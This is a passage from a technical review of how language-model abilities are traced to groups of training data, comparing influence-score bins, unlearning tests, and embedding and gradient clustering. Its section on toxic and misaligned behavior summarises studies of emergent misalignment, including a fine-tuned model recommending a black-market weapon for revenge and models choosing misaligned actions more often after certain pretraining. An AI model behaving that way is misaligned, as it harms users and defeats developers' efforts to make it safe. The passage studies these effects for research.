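Mixing experiments can test only a few groups at a time because each new mixture needs another training run. Influence scores can cover hundreds of groups at once, so researchers can score a set of documents, sort them by topic, format or both, and see whether different text appears to support an ability. The fullest example is Matlin and colleagues' study of social reasoning, which examined OLMo3-7B, an open model from Ai2 with 7 billion parameters, and its training corpus, Dolma 3.

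They ran WebOrganizer's classifiers on the corpus's web pages and PDFs, which placed each document in one of the 576 topic-and-format bins. From each bin they sampled up to 10,000 documents, or 5.68 million in total. They then estimated each document's influence on four benchmarks:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | MMLU Social Sciences |
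| Science and technology | ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | MMLU STEM |

If the model's social reasoning came simply from text on social subjects, the two social benchmarks should favor much the same bins.

### From document scores to bin scores

The scores come from TrackStar, an influence method built for large corpora. It compresses each document's gradient with random projections, adjusts it for the curvature of the training loss and scales it to a length of one. It then takes the dot product of the result and a gradient computed the same way for a benchmark question and its correct answer, so a document scores high when the two gradients point in similar directions.

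Matlin and colleagues averaged these scores over all the documents in a bin and all the questions in a benchmark, using the mean influence formula given earlier. Because each score is a product of two gradients, averaging the question gradients first gives the same result as scoring every question separately and then averaging the scores. They could therefore score each document once per benchmark, even though they used 10,000 questions from SocialIQA alone.

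They then standardized the bin scores within each benchmark:

$$z_k = \frac{\bar{s}_k - m}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_k$ is the mean influence of bin $k$, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all 576 bin scores. A standardized score of +2 means a bin is two standard deviations above the average bin. The scores show which bins matter most for a benchmark, but they can't show whether one benchmark depends more on its best bins than another does. A score of zero means average influence, so a bin with a slightly negative score might still help a little.

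### Three answers from one set of scores

Each topic's score is the mean of its 24 bins, one per format, and each format's score is the mean of its 24 bins, one per topic. The table lists the scores that stand out.

| Way of sorting | SocialIQA | The other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Literature and Social Life | Industrial, and Science & Technology |
| Format | Customer Support (+1.07) | Documentation (+1.97 to +2.40) |
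| Bin | Literature with Customer Support (+16.0) | Industrial with Documentation |

When text is grouped by topic, the SocialIQA results suggest that models learn social reasoning from writing about books and relationships. When it is grouped by format, help pages seem to be the best source. When it is grouped into bins that each combine a topic and a format, one bin is far ahead, but the next seven are all documentation, structured data or legal notices on subjects such as industry and health. Industrial with Documentation ranks second for SocialIQA and first for the other three benchmarks.

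Literature with Customer Support scored −7.31 for MMLU Social Sciences, −5.75 for MMLU STEM and −1.92 for ARC-Challenge in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study.

This bin has a large effect on the topic and format results. The squares of 576 standardized scores add up to about 576, and this bin's score of 16 contributes 256 of that, so it accounts for about 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's scores. It also contributes 0.67 (16/24) of the Customer Support average of 1.07. The other 23 Customer Support bins average about 0.42, no higher than Documentation's 0.44.

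The result for Literature depends on the bin even more. Literature has the largest difference in favor of SocialIQA over ARC-Challenge, at 0.91. Without the bin, the difference falls to about 0.17, well below the 0.48 for Education & Jobs. Matlin and colleagues argue that the topic and format averages show a pattern beyond one extreme bin, but this does not seem to hold for Literature. The finding for Social Life is safer. Its average for SocialIQA is 0.59 higher than for the other benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.85, while the interval for Literature runs from 0.01 to 2.94.

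### Is SocialIQA really different?

Matlin and colleagues also compared the benchmarks across all 576 bins. SocialIQA's scores correlated with those of the other three at only 0.06 to 0.22. The paper reports correlations among those three of 0.76 to 0.86 in the main text, but 0.53 to 0.86 in two figure captions.

The wider range must be right, because another number in the paper rules out the narrower one. SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks average 0.12, and an appendix reports that the average correlation among those benchmarks is 0.52 higher, or about 0.64. The three correlations among them can't average 0.64 if all are at least 0.76, but they can if two are close to 0.53 and the third is 0.86.

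The extreme bin also makes SocialIQA look more unusual than it is. A correlation between two sets of standardized scores is the average of their products, so this bin alone contributes 16.0 × (−7.31) / 576, or about −0.20, to the correlation with MMLU Social Sciences. Leaving the bin out would raise SocialIQA's three correlations to about 0.35–0.37. SocialIQA would still differ most from the other benchmarks, but by a smaller margin.

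### What is in the extreme bin?

The combination of labels is strange because Literature mainly means writing about books and ideas, while Customer Support covers troubleshooting guides for the public. Matlin and colleagues describe the bin's contents as short, conversational questions and answers from book clubs. The documents average 245 words and use "you" and similar words about three times as often as the sampled text as a whole.

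Questions from a book club aren't troubleshooting guides and seem to fit better under Q&A Forum or FAQ, so the classifier may have mislabelled many of them. The bin has about 34,000 documents, whereas Literature with Creative Writing has 10.7 million. If the classifier mislabelled just 0.3% of those stories and poems as Customer Support, that would produce about 32,000 errors, almost as many documents as the bin contains. A rare group can therefore consist mostly of errors even when the classifier labels most pages correctly.

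The bin may also contain many near-copies. Matlin and colleagues removed duplicates by document identifier, so pages that share a template but have different identifiers could remain. The mean score of 10,000 similar pages is more likely to be extreme than the mean of 10,000 varied pages. Results from six further tests, on subjects such as negotiation, bias and understanding other people's beliefs, fit this explanation. Literature with Customer Support scored positive on all six, with an average of +4.7. History with Customer Support, which has only about 7,700 documents, scored negative on all six, with an average of −9.3. It is hard to see why help pages about books would support social understanding so strongly while help pages about history do the opposite.

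Still, the bin's score was also positive on the other tests, so it is not just noise in SocialIQA's questions. It was also much higher for the SocialIQA questions that the model answered correctly (+17.6) than for those it got wrong (+4.5). Reading a few hundred of the documents would show whether they share a conversational style or just a template. The corpus and classifiers are public, but Matlin and colleagues have chosen not to release scores for individual documents, so anyone looking for the most influential pages would have to recompute the scores.

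### Equal samples from unequal bins

The largest bin, Science & Technology with Academic Writing, has 44 million documents, and the smallest, Social Life with Documentation, has 436. Sampling up to 10,000 documents from each bin gives rare bins the same weight as common ones. Matlin and colleagues did this because a proportional sample of the same total size would have left 426 of the 576 bins with fewer than 10,000 documents, and many with too few for a stable score.

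Averaging the bins into topics gives each bin equal weight, so the 34,000 documents in Literature with Customer Support count as much toward the Literature score as the 10.7 million in Literature with Creative Writing. A high Literature score is therefore weak evidence about a typical page on literature.

When Matlin and colleagues also weighted the bins by token count, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from technical and tutorial bins, because those contain so much more text. The weighted and unweighted rankings measure different things, as the mean and the total did earlier.

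Matlin and colleagues didn't assign bins to about 13% of the documents in Dolma 3 because WebOrganizer's categories are meant for ordinary web pages. These documents were code, mathematical web pages, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles. The study therefore can't show whether code supports scientific reasoning, even though code was highly influential in the study by Ruis and colleagues.

### The unlearning test

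To test whether the high-scoring documents matter, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which changes a finished model so that it becomes worse at predicting chosen text. It costs far less than retraining. Their method combines two gradients, one from text that the model should retain and one from text that it should forget:

$$g = \frac{g_{\text{retain}}}{\lVert g_{\text{retain}} \rVert} - \frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}} \rVert}.$$

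Each step moves the parameters against $g$, which lowers the loss on the first kind of text and raises it on the second. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps either one from dominating.

For each of the 24 topics, they made the model forget the 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark. As a control, they made another copy of the model forget 200 random documents from the same topic. They repeated this with three random seeds, which gave 72 pairs of runs per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it forgot the influential documents than when it forgot the random ones.

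| Benchmark | Median extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 | 0.00001 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.028 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.227 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | above 0.99 |

The result is clear for SocialIQA but weak for MMLU STEM, where the interval includes zero and a second test, based on topic averages, found no significant effect. There is no evidence of an effect for MMLU Social Sciences. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less harm than forgetting random ones.

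Even the SocialIQA result is weaker evidence than retraining would provide. TrackStar selects documents whose gradients align with those of the benchmark, and unlearning them moves the parameters in the opposite direction from training. Unlearning is therefore likely to reduce benchmark performance somewhat even if the model originally learned the ability from other text.

This test compares documents within a topic, so it doesn't show that one topic matters more than another. A second experiment comes closer to comparing topics. Matlin and colleagues made the model forget 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, then compared the damage with the effect of forgetting 2,000 documents drawn from the whole corpus. Forgetting Education & Jobs documents did the most harm on average, lowering SocialIQA by 2.7 points and MMLU Social Sciences by 2.6. But forgetting documents from the whole corpus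 did about as much harm as forgetting most single topics, so most of the topic effects are hard to separate from the general damage from unlearning.

Neither experiment unlearned a single bin, and the second used only documents of at least 512 tokens, which probably excluded most of Literature with Customer Support. The study therefore did not causally test its most striking score.

Matlin and colleagues also asked whether sorting by topic helps, compared with forgetting the most influential documents in the corpus. They measured selectivity, the damage to the intended benchmark divided by the average damage to the other three. Restricting the forgotten documents to the topic of each benchmark's highest-scoring bin reduced selectivity on all three benchmarks where they could measure it. For SocialIQA, it fell from 14.4 to 8.6.

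They then tried three candidate topics for each benchmark and kept the most selective one. With these topics, the restriction roughly doubled selectivity for SocialIQA and raised it by 45% for MMLU STEM, but cut it by 85% for MMLU Social Sciences. Choosing a topic after seeing its results favors the taxonomy, so these gains are probably overstated.

Influence scores also poorly predicted which topics mattered for a test of understanding other people's thoughts and intentions. Forgetting Social Life lowered accuracy more than forgetting any other topic, by 12 or 24 points depending on the scoring rule, yet its influence score was only middling. Forgetting Science & Technology made almost no difference. Across all 24 topics, the ranking by influence had almost no relation to the ranking by drop in accuracy.

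All of these results come from one model and one corpus. Matlin and colleagues have begun to repeat the analysis on two other open models but have not yet published the results.

### Text that matters early and text that matters late

Matlin and colleagues computed their gradients after pretraining had finished, so they could have missed text that was useful only near the start. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, followed influence through whole training runs. They did not use a benchmark. Instead, they measured how far each training step moved the parameters toward their final values:

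$$\lVert \theta^* - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta^* - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the model's parameters before step $t$, and $\theta^*$ its parameters at the end of training. Nishida and colleagues estimated how much of this movement came from each example, using saved checkpoints from 18 versions of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile.

Nishida and colleagues labelled the text with an NVIDIA classifier that sorts it into 26 subject categories. Between each pair of checkpoints, they took 100 examples from every category and looked at which categories were most common in the top and bottom 5%. In the first half of training, Science and Computers & Electronics made up much of the bottom 5%. Later, these two categories became less common there and more common in the top 5%, while Books & Literature became more common in the bottom 5%. They saw much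 the same shift in models of different sizes and with different random seeds.

This finding may help explain why Literature scored poorly for three of the four benchmarks in OLMo3-7B, since those scores describe a model at the end of training. However, the categories differ, because WebOrganizer's Literature excludes most novels, a rule NVIDIA's classifier does not follow. The shift also concerns movement in parameter space rather than an ability.

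When Nishida and colleagues measured influence on the loss for text from particular subjects, they did not consistently find the shift from literature to science. Early in training, the most influential examples tended to share the target text's subject. The order in which subjects matter therefore depends on what researchers measure as well as on how they label the text.

A somewhat similar change has appeared with source labels. Nishida and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who used mathematical text as the target and found that general web text contributed more early in training and less later, while arXiv and GitHub had unusually high value.

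### A group's name may not be the reason for its score

A high score for Social Life suggests that the model learned from text about relationships, but the influential documents might share some other property. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how often influence methods find text with the property that matters. They trained some small models on a full corpus and others on the same corpus without sentences that had a particular property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun like "himself" or both names in a fact. They looked only at questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so there was good evidence that the removed sentences mattered.

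On average, sentences with the property had more influence than the rest, but the ten most influential sentences for each question often lacked it. Depending on the method and the model, up to 86% of these ten had the property for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexive pronouns and at most 35% for facts. Of the three influence methods, TrackStar did best on facts, but another method did better on grammar.

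Many of the other influential sentences were less directly related to the question. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

Sindlinger and colleagues also found that fragments such as a place and a date ranked surprisingly high. They attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Matlin and colleagues scaled their gradients too, and the documents in their extreme bin are short, so the scaling could have raised that bin's score.

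Two of the properties, including reflexive pronouns, were hard to find from the correct answer alone. The influence methods did better on these when Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer, which removed whatever the two answers had in common. Matlin and colleagues used only correct answers, so some of their scores may reflect features that every answer to a benchmark shares, such as style or layout. This might be one reason Documentation scores well on all four benchmarks.

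These experiments used much smaller models than OLMo3-7B and scored sentences instead of documents. They also support using groups in one respect, because the influence methods were more reliable on average than for individual sentences, but averaging can't correct a misleading group name. If conversational language helps on SocialIQA, a group of book-club pages, relationship forums or celebrity interviews could score high, and each group's name would suggest a different explanation. Researchers could check by comparing conversational and formal pages on the same topic.

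### Toxic and misaligned behavior

The same problem arises when researchers look for the source of harmful behavior. The risky financial advice described earlier caused emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the resulting answers to groups of fine-tuning examples.

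The groups come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. Each feature defines a group, which contains every example that activates it, so the groups overlap. The autoencoder was made for a Gemma model, but the model under study was Qwen2.5-7B.

In one case, the fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and it also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. Kowal and colleagues then replaced the answer with a direction in the model's activity that represents evil behavior:

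$$I_v(z) = \nabla f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z).$$

Here $f_v(x)$ measures how strongly the prompt $x$ activates direction $v$, and $z$ is a training example. The groups were the same as before, but under the new definition of the behavior, the leading ones concerned slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, crime and criticism of society. Kowal and colleagues removed the leading groups and fine-tuned the model again. Removing the groups found with their method reduced evil answers more than removing those found with ordinary influence functions. This is causal evidence about fine-tuning data, but not about pretraining.

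In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of emergent misalignment in web text. They found features that were more active in misaligned models than in well-behaved ones. Strengthening one of these features caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

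Yet fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned. Fine-tuning did so reliably only after Vetter and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the same content as instructions and answers. The effect therefore depended on the question-and-answer format or the new phrasing as well as the subject matter. A taxonomy based only on topics would put both versions in the same group. The documents also came from a stand-in corpus, because the models' actual pretraining data is not public, so the search shows what activates the features but not where the models learned them.

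The most direct evidence about pretraining comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which compared models trained with and without web text that discusses AI. On one set of questions, the model trained on all the text chose misaligned actions 45% of the time, and the model trained without discussion of AI did so 31% of the time. On a second set, the rates were 40% and 22%. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training tokens, raised the rate on the first set from 45% to 51%.

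Discussion of AI is narrower than any of WebOrganizer's topics and can appear in news, fiction, forums and research papers. A study that grouped text only by source label or broad topic would have spread this discussion across many groups and might have missed its effect.

For toxicity, Coalson and colleagues' work, described earlier, compared documents with individual tokens, not sources with topics or clusters. No published study appears to have compared source labels with learned clusters as explanations for toxic or misaligned behavior. The nearest result comes from Rosser and Lee's fine-tuning experiment, but its design was bound to favor the source label.

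## How does the embedding model change the groups?

K-means groups documents whose embeddings are close together, so replacing the embedding model can move documents between groups even if the text, the algorithm and the number of clusters stay the same.

*From Topic to Transition Structure* (2026) compares two clusterings of the same passages from about 10,000 books, made with the same algorithm. One used embeddings from BGE, the model family that DataWeave used. These embeddings tend to place passages with similar vocabulary together. The other used a representation trained to capture how one kind of passage leads to another. A typical cluster drew on 1,905 books with BGE and 4,508 with the other representation. In a smaller collection of about 2,000 books, the BGE clusters were broader. Broader clusters are not necessarily better, since a network with random weights produced clusters that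 spanned 8,553 books on average.

### Five embeddings of the Pile

Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison on pretraining data in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*. They tested three existing embedding models: the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and BERT, both from 2018, and Gecko, a 2024 model for retrieval. They also trained a small language model (200 million parameters) on text from the Pile and took two kinds of embedding from it. Its token embeddings are averages of the model's input vectors for single tokens, so they ignore word order. Its output embeddings are averages of the activity in its final layer.

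Sam and colleagues cut the Pile into sequences of 1,280 tokens, each of which could contain several short documents. They compressed every embedding to 64 numbers and ran a version of k-means that keeps clusters roughly equal in size, averaging 25 to 150 sequences each.

They then measured whether the clusters gathered text that a 1.7-billion-parameter model found equally hard to predict. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on sequence $i$, $\bar\ell$ the average loss over all $n$ sequences, and $\bar\ell_k$ the average in cluster $C_k$, which has $n_k$ members. With $K$ clusters, the *variance reduction* is

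$$V = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in C_k}(\ell_i-\bar\ell_k)^2}.$$

$V$ is about 1 for random clusters. The overall variance was 0.521 after 26,000 training steps, so a $V$ of 2 would mean an average variance of about 0.26 within clusters. If the clusters are equal in size, $1 - 1/V$ is the share of variance between groups defined earlier, but calculated from losses instead of influence scores.

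Both kinds of embedding from the small language model grouped losses much better than the three existing models did, at every cluster size and at all three checkpoints tested. Gecko did no better than BERT or USE, although it is newer and better at retrieval.

However, the comparison favored the small language model. Sam and colleagues trained it on the same corpus and with the same objective as the model whose losses they measured. They also gave the three existing models only the first 512 tokens of each sequence, or 40% of it, but averaged the small model's embeddings over the whole sequence. Some of the difference may therefore come from how much text each model received.

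Two researchers who use the same embedding model can still get different groups if they compress the embeddings differently. Sam and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Replacing it with random projection made the clusters worse at grouping losses, and keeping more than 64 numbers per embedding made them better.

### Agreement with source labels

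Sam and colleagues also measured *cluster purity*, the share of a cluster that comes from its most common source, averaged over all clusters:

$$P = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\max_s |C_k \cap D_s|}{|C_k|}.$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of sequences from source $s$. A cluster with 60 sequences from GitHub, 30 from Stack Exchange and 10 from arXiv has a purity of 0.6. Most of the embedding models produced fairly pure clusters, and the small language model's were the purest. Gecko's were the third purest, but it grouped losses poorly, so purity alone does not explain how well an embedding does this.

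Sam and colleagues treat purity as a merit because people chose the Pile's sources to complement one another, so an embedding model that recovers those sources without seeing their names matches human judgment about which texts differ. Purity is a reasonable check that the embeddings contain useful information, but a poor goal for attribution. If clusters reproduced the source labels perfectly, a researcher could skip clustering and use the labels. A perfectly pure partition would also put two copies of a chemistry tutorial in different clusters if one came from C4 and the other from Common Crawl.

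Purity also depends on the sizes of the sources and clusters. In a corpus like OLMo-2's, where web text makes up 95.5% of the mixture, random clusters would have a purity of about 0.955. If every sequence had its own cluster, purity would be 1.

In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues say that in a good partition, documents within a group should be alike in distribution and meaning, and the groups should differ from each other in distribution, style or type of task. Groups based on source labels can fail both requirements, especially when the sources are web crawls.

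### What happened when models trained on the results

In a third test, Sam and colleagues used the embeddings to remove redundant text. They formed clusters of about five sequences each by limiting how far apart the members could be, and kept only the sequence nearest the center of each cluster. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of the selected text and repeated each pretraining run three times.

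A fixed distance threshold like CLIMB's is hard to reuse with another embedding model. With Gecko, a threshold of 0.2 gave about 220 million clusters, while with BERT, a threshold of 0.001 gave about 175 million.

The table gives the average score on all 23 tasks and the average without LAMBADA, which tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Basis for selecting text | All 23 tasks | Without LAMBADA |
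|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 51.92 | 53.31 |
| USE | 52.85 | 53.89 |
| BERT | 53.07 | 53.91 |
| Gecko | 53.30 | 53.91 |
| Small model, token embeddings | 53.13 | 54.12 |
| Small model, output embeddings | 53.83 | 54.74 |

All five embeddings beat random selection. Gecko had the second-highest average, but only because of LAMBADA, where it scored 40.1 and random selection scored 21.4. On the other 22 tasks, the three existing models scored almost the same. The small model's token embeddings did slightly better than all three, even though they ignore word order.

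These results are about removing near-duplicates, so they don't show which embedding model produces the best groups for attribution. A cluster of five sequences identifies texts that are almost interchangeable. In an attribution study, one group may contain millions of documents, and its boundaries depend on much larger differences between texts.

### From similar text to similar training

Attribution concerns what a document changes in the model, and neither similar wording nor similar loss guarantees a similar change. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on document $i$. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on that document, the loss on document $j$ becomes approximately

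$$\ell(z_j,\theta-\eta g_i) \approx \ell(z_j,\theta)-\eta\,g_i^\top g_j.$$

If the product $g_i^\top g_j$ of two documents' gradients is positive, training on one document also helps the model predict the other. Two nearly identical worksheets that give different answers to the same multiplication will have close embeddings, but training on them pushes the model toward different answers. A proof and a computer program may share few words, yet training on either may help the model learn some of the same reasoning steps.

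Grouping by gradient has a direct advantage for attribution. A first-order influence score is a product $s_i = a^\top g_i$, where the vector $a$ depends on the target ability and the curvature but not on the document. It follows that

$$|s_i-s_j| \leq \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert.$$

Documents with nearly equal gradients therefore have nearly equal scores for any ability, so a single group score represents each document well. Similar ordinary embeddings don't guarantee similar scores. The guarantee for gradients also weakens when researchers compress them or compare only their directions, as they usually must.

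### How DIDS clusters gradients

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DIDS*, clustered about 939,000 instruction examples from 18 sources. They computed gradients with a 500-million-parameter model instead of the 8-billion-parameter model they wanted to train, and only for the last 10% of the smaller model's layers. They kept the 10% of entries with the largest magnitudes in each gradient, then used random projection to reduce the result to 1,024 numbers. Finally, they sorted these vectors into 72 groups with k-means.

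Random projection replaces a vector's entries with randomly weighted sums of them, which roughly preserves the distances between vectors. A standard result guarantees that, for $m$ vectors, some projection to more than $8\ln(m)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions changes no squared distance by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. With 939,000 examples and 1,024 dimensions, this worst-case limit is about 0.33, but the error for a typical pair is a few percent.

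Keeping only the largest entries has no such guarantee. Suppose two gradients have ten entries each. One has a 2 in first place, the other has a 2 in second place, and all their remaining entries are 1. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 0.92. If we keep only the largest entry in each, the similarity falls to 0. Documents that share many small effects can therefore look unrelated.

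Shi and colleagues describe the clustering step in two ways, as a refinement of existing categories and as a clustering of all the examples together. Part of their argument for using gradients involves pairs such as a proof and a program from different sources, which could be in the same group only if all the examples are clustered together.

Replacing the gradient clusters with BERT clusters lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 46.9 to 45.1. This is the most direct evidence that gradient groups can be more useful than text groups, but it comes from instruction data and concerns mixture weights, not attribution.

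### Groups that change during pretraining

*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* applies a similar idea to pretraining with a method called DoGraph. Because the gradients of different sources overlap more as training proceeds, DoGraph repeats the clustering during training. It projects each document's gradient to 5,000 dimensions, forms 11 groups with k-means and sets new group weights. The best version gives more weight to groups with more consistent gradients. Later in training, the groups contained text from several sources.

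The table compares DoGraph with methods that reweight source groups and with one that weights individual documents by their loss. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Method | 300M model, SlimPajama | 1.1B model, the Pile | 3B model, the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weighting | 35.4 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| DoReMi, by source | 36.5 | 41.7 | 41.6 |
| RegMix, by source | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
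| Individual documents, by loss | 37.2 | 39.9 | 41.7 |
| DoGraph, by gradient cluster | 37.9 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

DoGraph has the highest average in each column, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. It differs from DoReMi and RegMix in both how it groups the text and how it sets the weights, so the gain may not come from the groups. On SlimPajama, weighting documents individually gave nearly the same held-out perplexity (3.10) as DoGraph (3.09). Xu and colleagues did not test embedding clusters in place of gradient clusters, so their experiment can't show which works better. Applying DoGraph's weighting rule to source labels and to embedding clusters would isolate the effect of the groups.

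### Subjects mix in gradient clusters

*GRADIENTSPACE* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) compared text similarity with gradient similarity for 500 pairs of sentences. The gradients were computed in Llama-2-7B for LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. The similarity of two sentences' embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients.

They then clustered 12,000 instruction examples, split equally among finance, creative writing, code and mathematics. The seven clusters only partly matched these categories. One combined code and finance, with typical words such as "function", "return", "price" and "calculate". Another had "explain", "because", "however" and "example", which suggests a style of explanation more than a subject. If so, an attribution study testing whether worked explanations support reasoning would need a group much like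 this one. Other clusters were easy to recognize, including one about stocks and loans and one of children's stories.

Another result from Sridharan and colleagues makes the gap between text and gradients look smaller. They needed a quick way to choose the right gradient cluster for a new question. Comparing the question's embedding with each cluster's average embedding was 95.1% accurate, and a small classifier on top of a text encoder was 99.4% accurate. So the text contains enough information to identify most gradient clusters, even if k-means on the embeddings would draw different boundaries. The sentence pairs may also have made the relationship between text and gradients look weaker than it is in longer, more varied documents.

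Sridharan and colleagues trained a separate LoRA add-on for each cluster. On the mixed dataset, Llama-2-7B reached 53.3% accuracy with embedding clusters and 59.1% with GradientSpace, their method of clustering by gradients. ELREA, an earlier method that compresses gradients by random projection before clustering them, reached 56.2%. Gradient clusters are not always better, since ELREA scored 52.4% on a test of school mathematics and embedding clusters scored 53.1%. ELREA also combines several add-ons for each answer, whereas GradientSpace picks one, so compression may not explain the difference between the two methods.

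### What gradient groups cost

Computing an embedding requires only a forward pass through a model, while computing a gradient also requires a backward pass through at least part of it. In the DIDS experiments, gradient clustering took 3.3 GPU hours per billion tokens, compared with 1.5 for BERT clustering. At the same rate, a trillion tokens would take 3,300 GPU hours instead of 1,500. This adds little to a developer's total compute, since training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 100 GPU hours per billion tokens. For a researcher who only wants to study an existing model, it may be a large part of the total compute.

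Gradient groups also depend on the checkpoint used to compute the gradients. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey of data strategies that gradient scores are specific to a model's state. Groups built from a finished model may therefore separate documents from which it learned the same thing a trillion tokens earlier.

Results across model sizes are more encouraging. DIDS scored 62.3, 62.4 and 62.5 when Shi and colleagues computed the clusters with models of 500 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the clusters could still have contained different documents despite the similar scores, and according to the survey, no theory guarantees that gradient groups carry over between model sizes.

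Gradient clusters are also harder to describe. If a researcher asked a language model to name the cluster with "price" and "function" by topic, as in CLIMB, it might answer finance or programming, but neither topic is what the documents have in common. An attribution result for such a cluster is hard to interpret or act on unless someone can describe the shared property and find it in new text.

Grouping documents by gradient and then scoring them by gradient at the same checkpoint can also be circular, because the groups are likely to have distinct scores by construction. Those scores are not independent evidence that the groups caused different abilities, so researchers still need to test that by retraining.

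### Would the ranking of groups change?

No published study appears to have repeated the same pretraining attribution after rebuilding the groups with a different embedding model, text length or k-means seed. We can therefore only infer how these choices affect which group ranks first from how they change the clusters.

A different embedding model could reverse the ranking of two clusters by moving a few documents between them. Suppose two clusters contain 1,000 documents each, with mean influence scores of 1.0 and 0.9. Switching embedding models moves 100 documents with a mean score of −1 from the second cluster to the first. The first cluster's mean falls to about 0.82 and the second's rises to about 1.11, so the ranking reverses although no document's score has changed. A large gap between clusters would be harder to reverse, unless one of them is small.

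The study of Pythia models by Nishida and colleagues comes closest to testing random seeds. Their runs changed the initial parameters, the order of the data, or both. The shift from literature to science broadly held in all three cases, but the same classifier assigned the topics every time, so the study did not test how stable the groups are.

Some evidence of stability comes from a different task. *Atlas* (2026) describes a system that uses clusters of questions to choose which model and tools should answer a new one. Its accuracy stayed between 63.1% and 63.9% with five embedding models, ranging from 300 million to 7 billion parameters. However, stable accuracy does not show that the groups were stable, because two different clusterings can lead to the same choice of model. This matters for an attribution study, which reports the groups themselves.

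A direct test for pretraining would take little extra compute once a researcher has influence scores for individual documents. The researcher could keep those scores fixed and rebuild the clusters with several embedding models, text lengths and seeds. Cluster numbers don't match between runs, so they can't be used to compare rankings. Instead, the researcher could give each document the mean score of its cluster in each run and correlate those values across runs. A high correlation would mean that largely the same text appears important regardless of the clustering.

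## How does the number of groups change the result?

A partition with more groups can show differences that are hidden in a coarser one. Splitting a group never lowers the between-group share of the variation in document scores, which follows from the earlier variance formula. But each new group adds another effect to estimate. When the estimates come from proxy models, researchers must either train more models or accept noisier results.

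### What each new group costs

Suppose researchers train $m$ proxy models on different mixtures of $d$ groups. Row $i$ of the matrix $\Pi$ lists each group's share in run $i$, and $y$ holds the results, such as the loss on a benchmark. If each result is a weighted sum of the shares plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the least-squares estimate of the group effects and its covariance are

$$\hat\beta = (\Pi^\top \Pi)^{-1}\Pi^\top y, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta) = \sigma^2(\Pi^\top \Pi)^{-1}.$$

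The diagonal of the covariance matrix gives the squared standard error of each group's coefficient. This version of the regression needs no intercept because the shares add up to one.

In the best case, each proxy model trains on a single group. With $m$ runs and $d$ groups, a group's coefficient is then the average result of its own $m/d$ runs, and the coefficient's variance is $\sigma^2 d/m$. With 24 groups and 512 runs, each group gets about 21 runs, but with 288 groups and 1,024 runs, each gets fewer than four.

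The noise also depends on the partition. Some of it comes from the randomness of training, and the rest comes from which documents happen to represent each group in a run. Baniecki and colleagues show that

$$\sigma^2 \leq \sigma_\eta^2 + b\,\max_k \sigma_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the training noise, $b$ is the number of text sequences in a run and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the sequences' scores within group $k$. Splitting mixed groups into more uniform ones lowers the second term but not the first. In the best case above, going from 24 groups to 288 with the same number of runs makes each coefficient's variance 12 times as large, unless the noise falls to a twelfth. How far the noise falls depends on the corpus and the ability, so the formula alone can't tell researchers how many groups to use.

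### Why the choice of mixtures matters

Proxy runs reveal little about single groups if their mixtures all resemble the natural corpus. Take a corpus with only tutorials and news, and let $x_i$ be the share of tutorials in run $i$. The variance of the estimated difference between the two groups' coefficients is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

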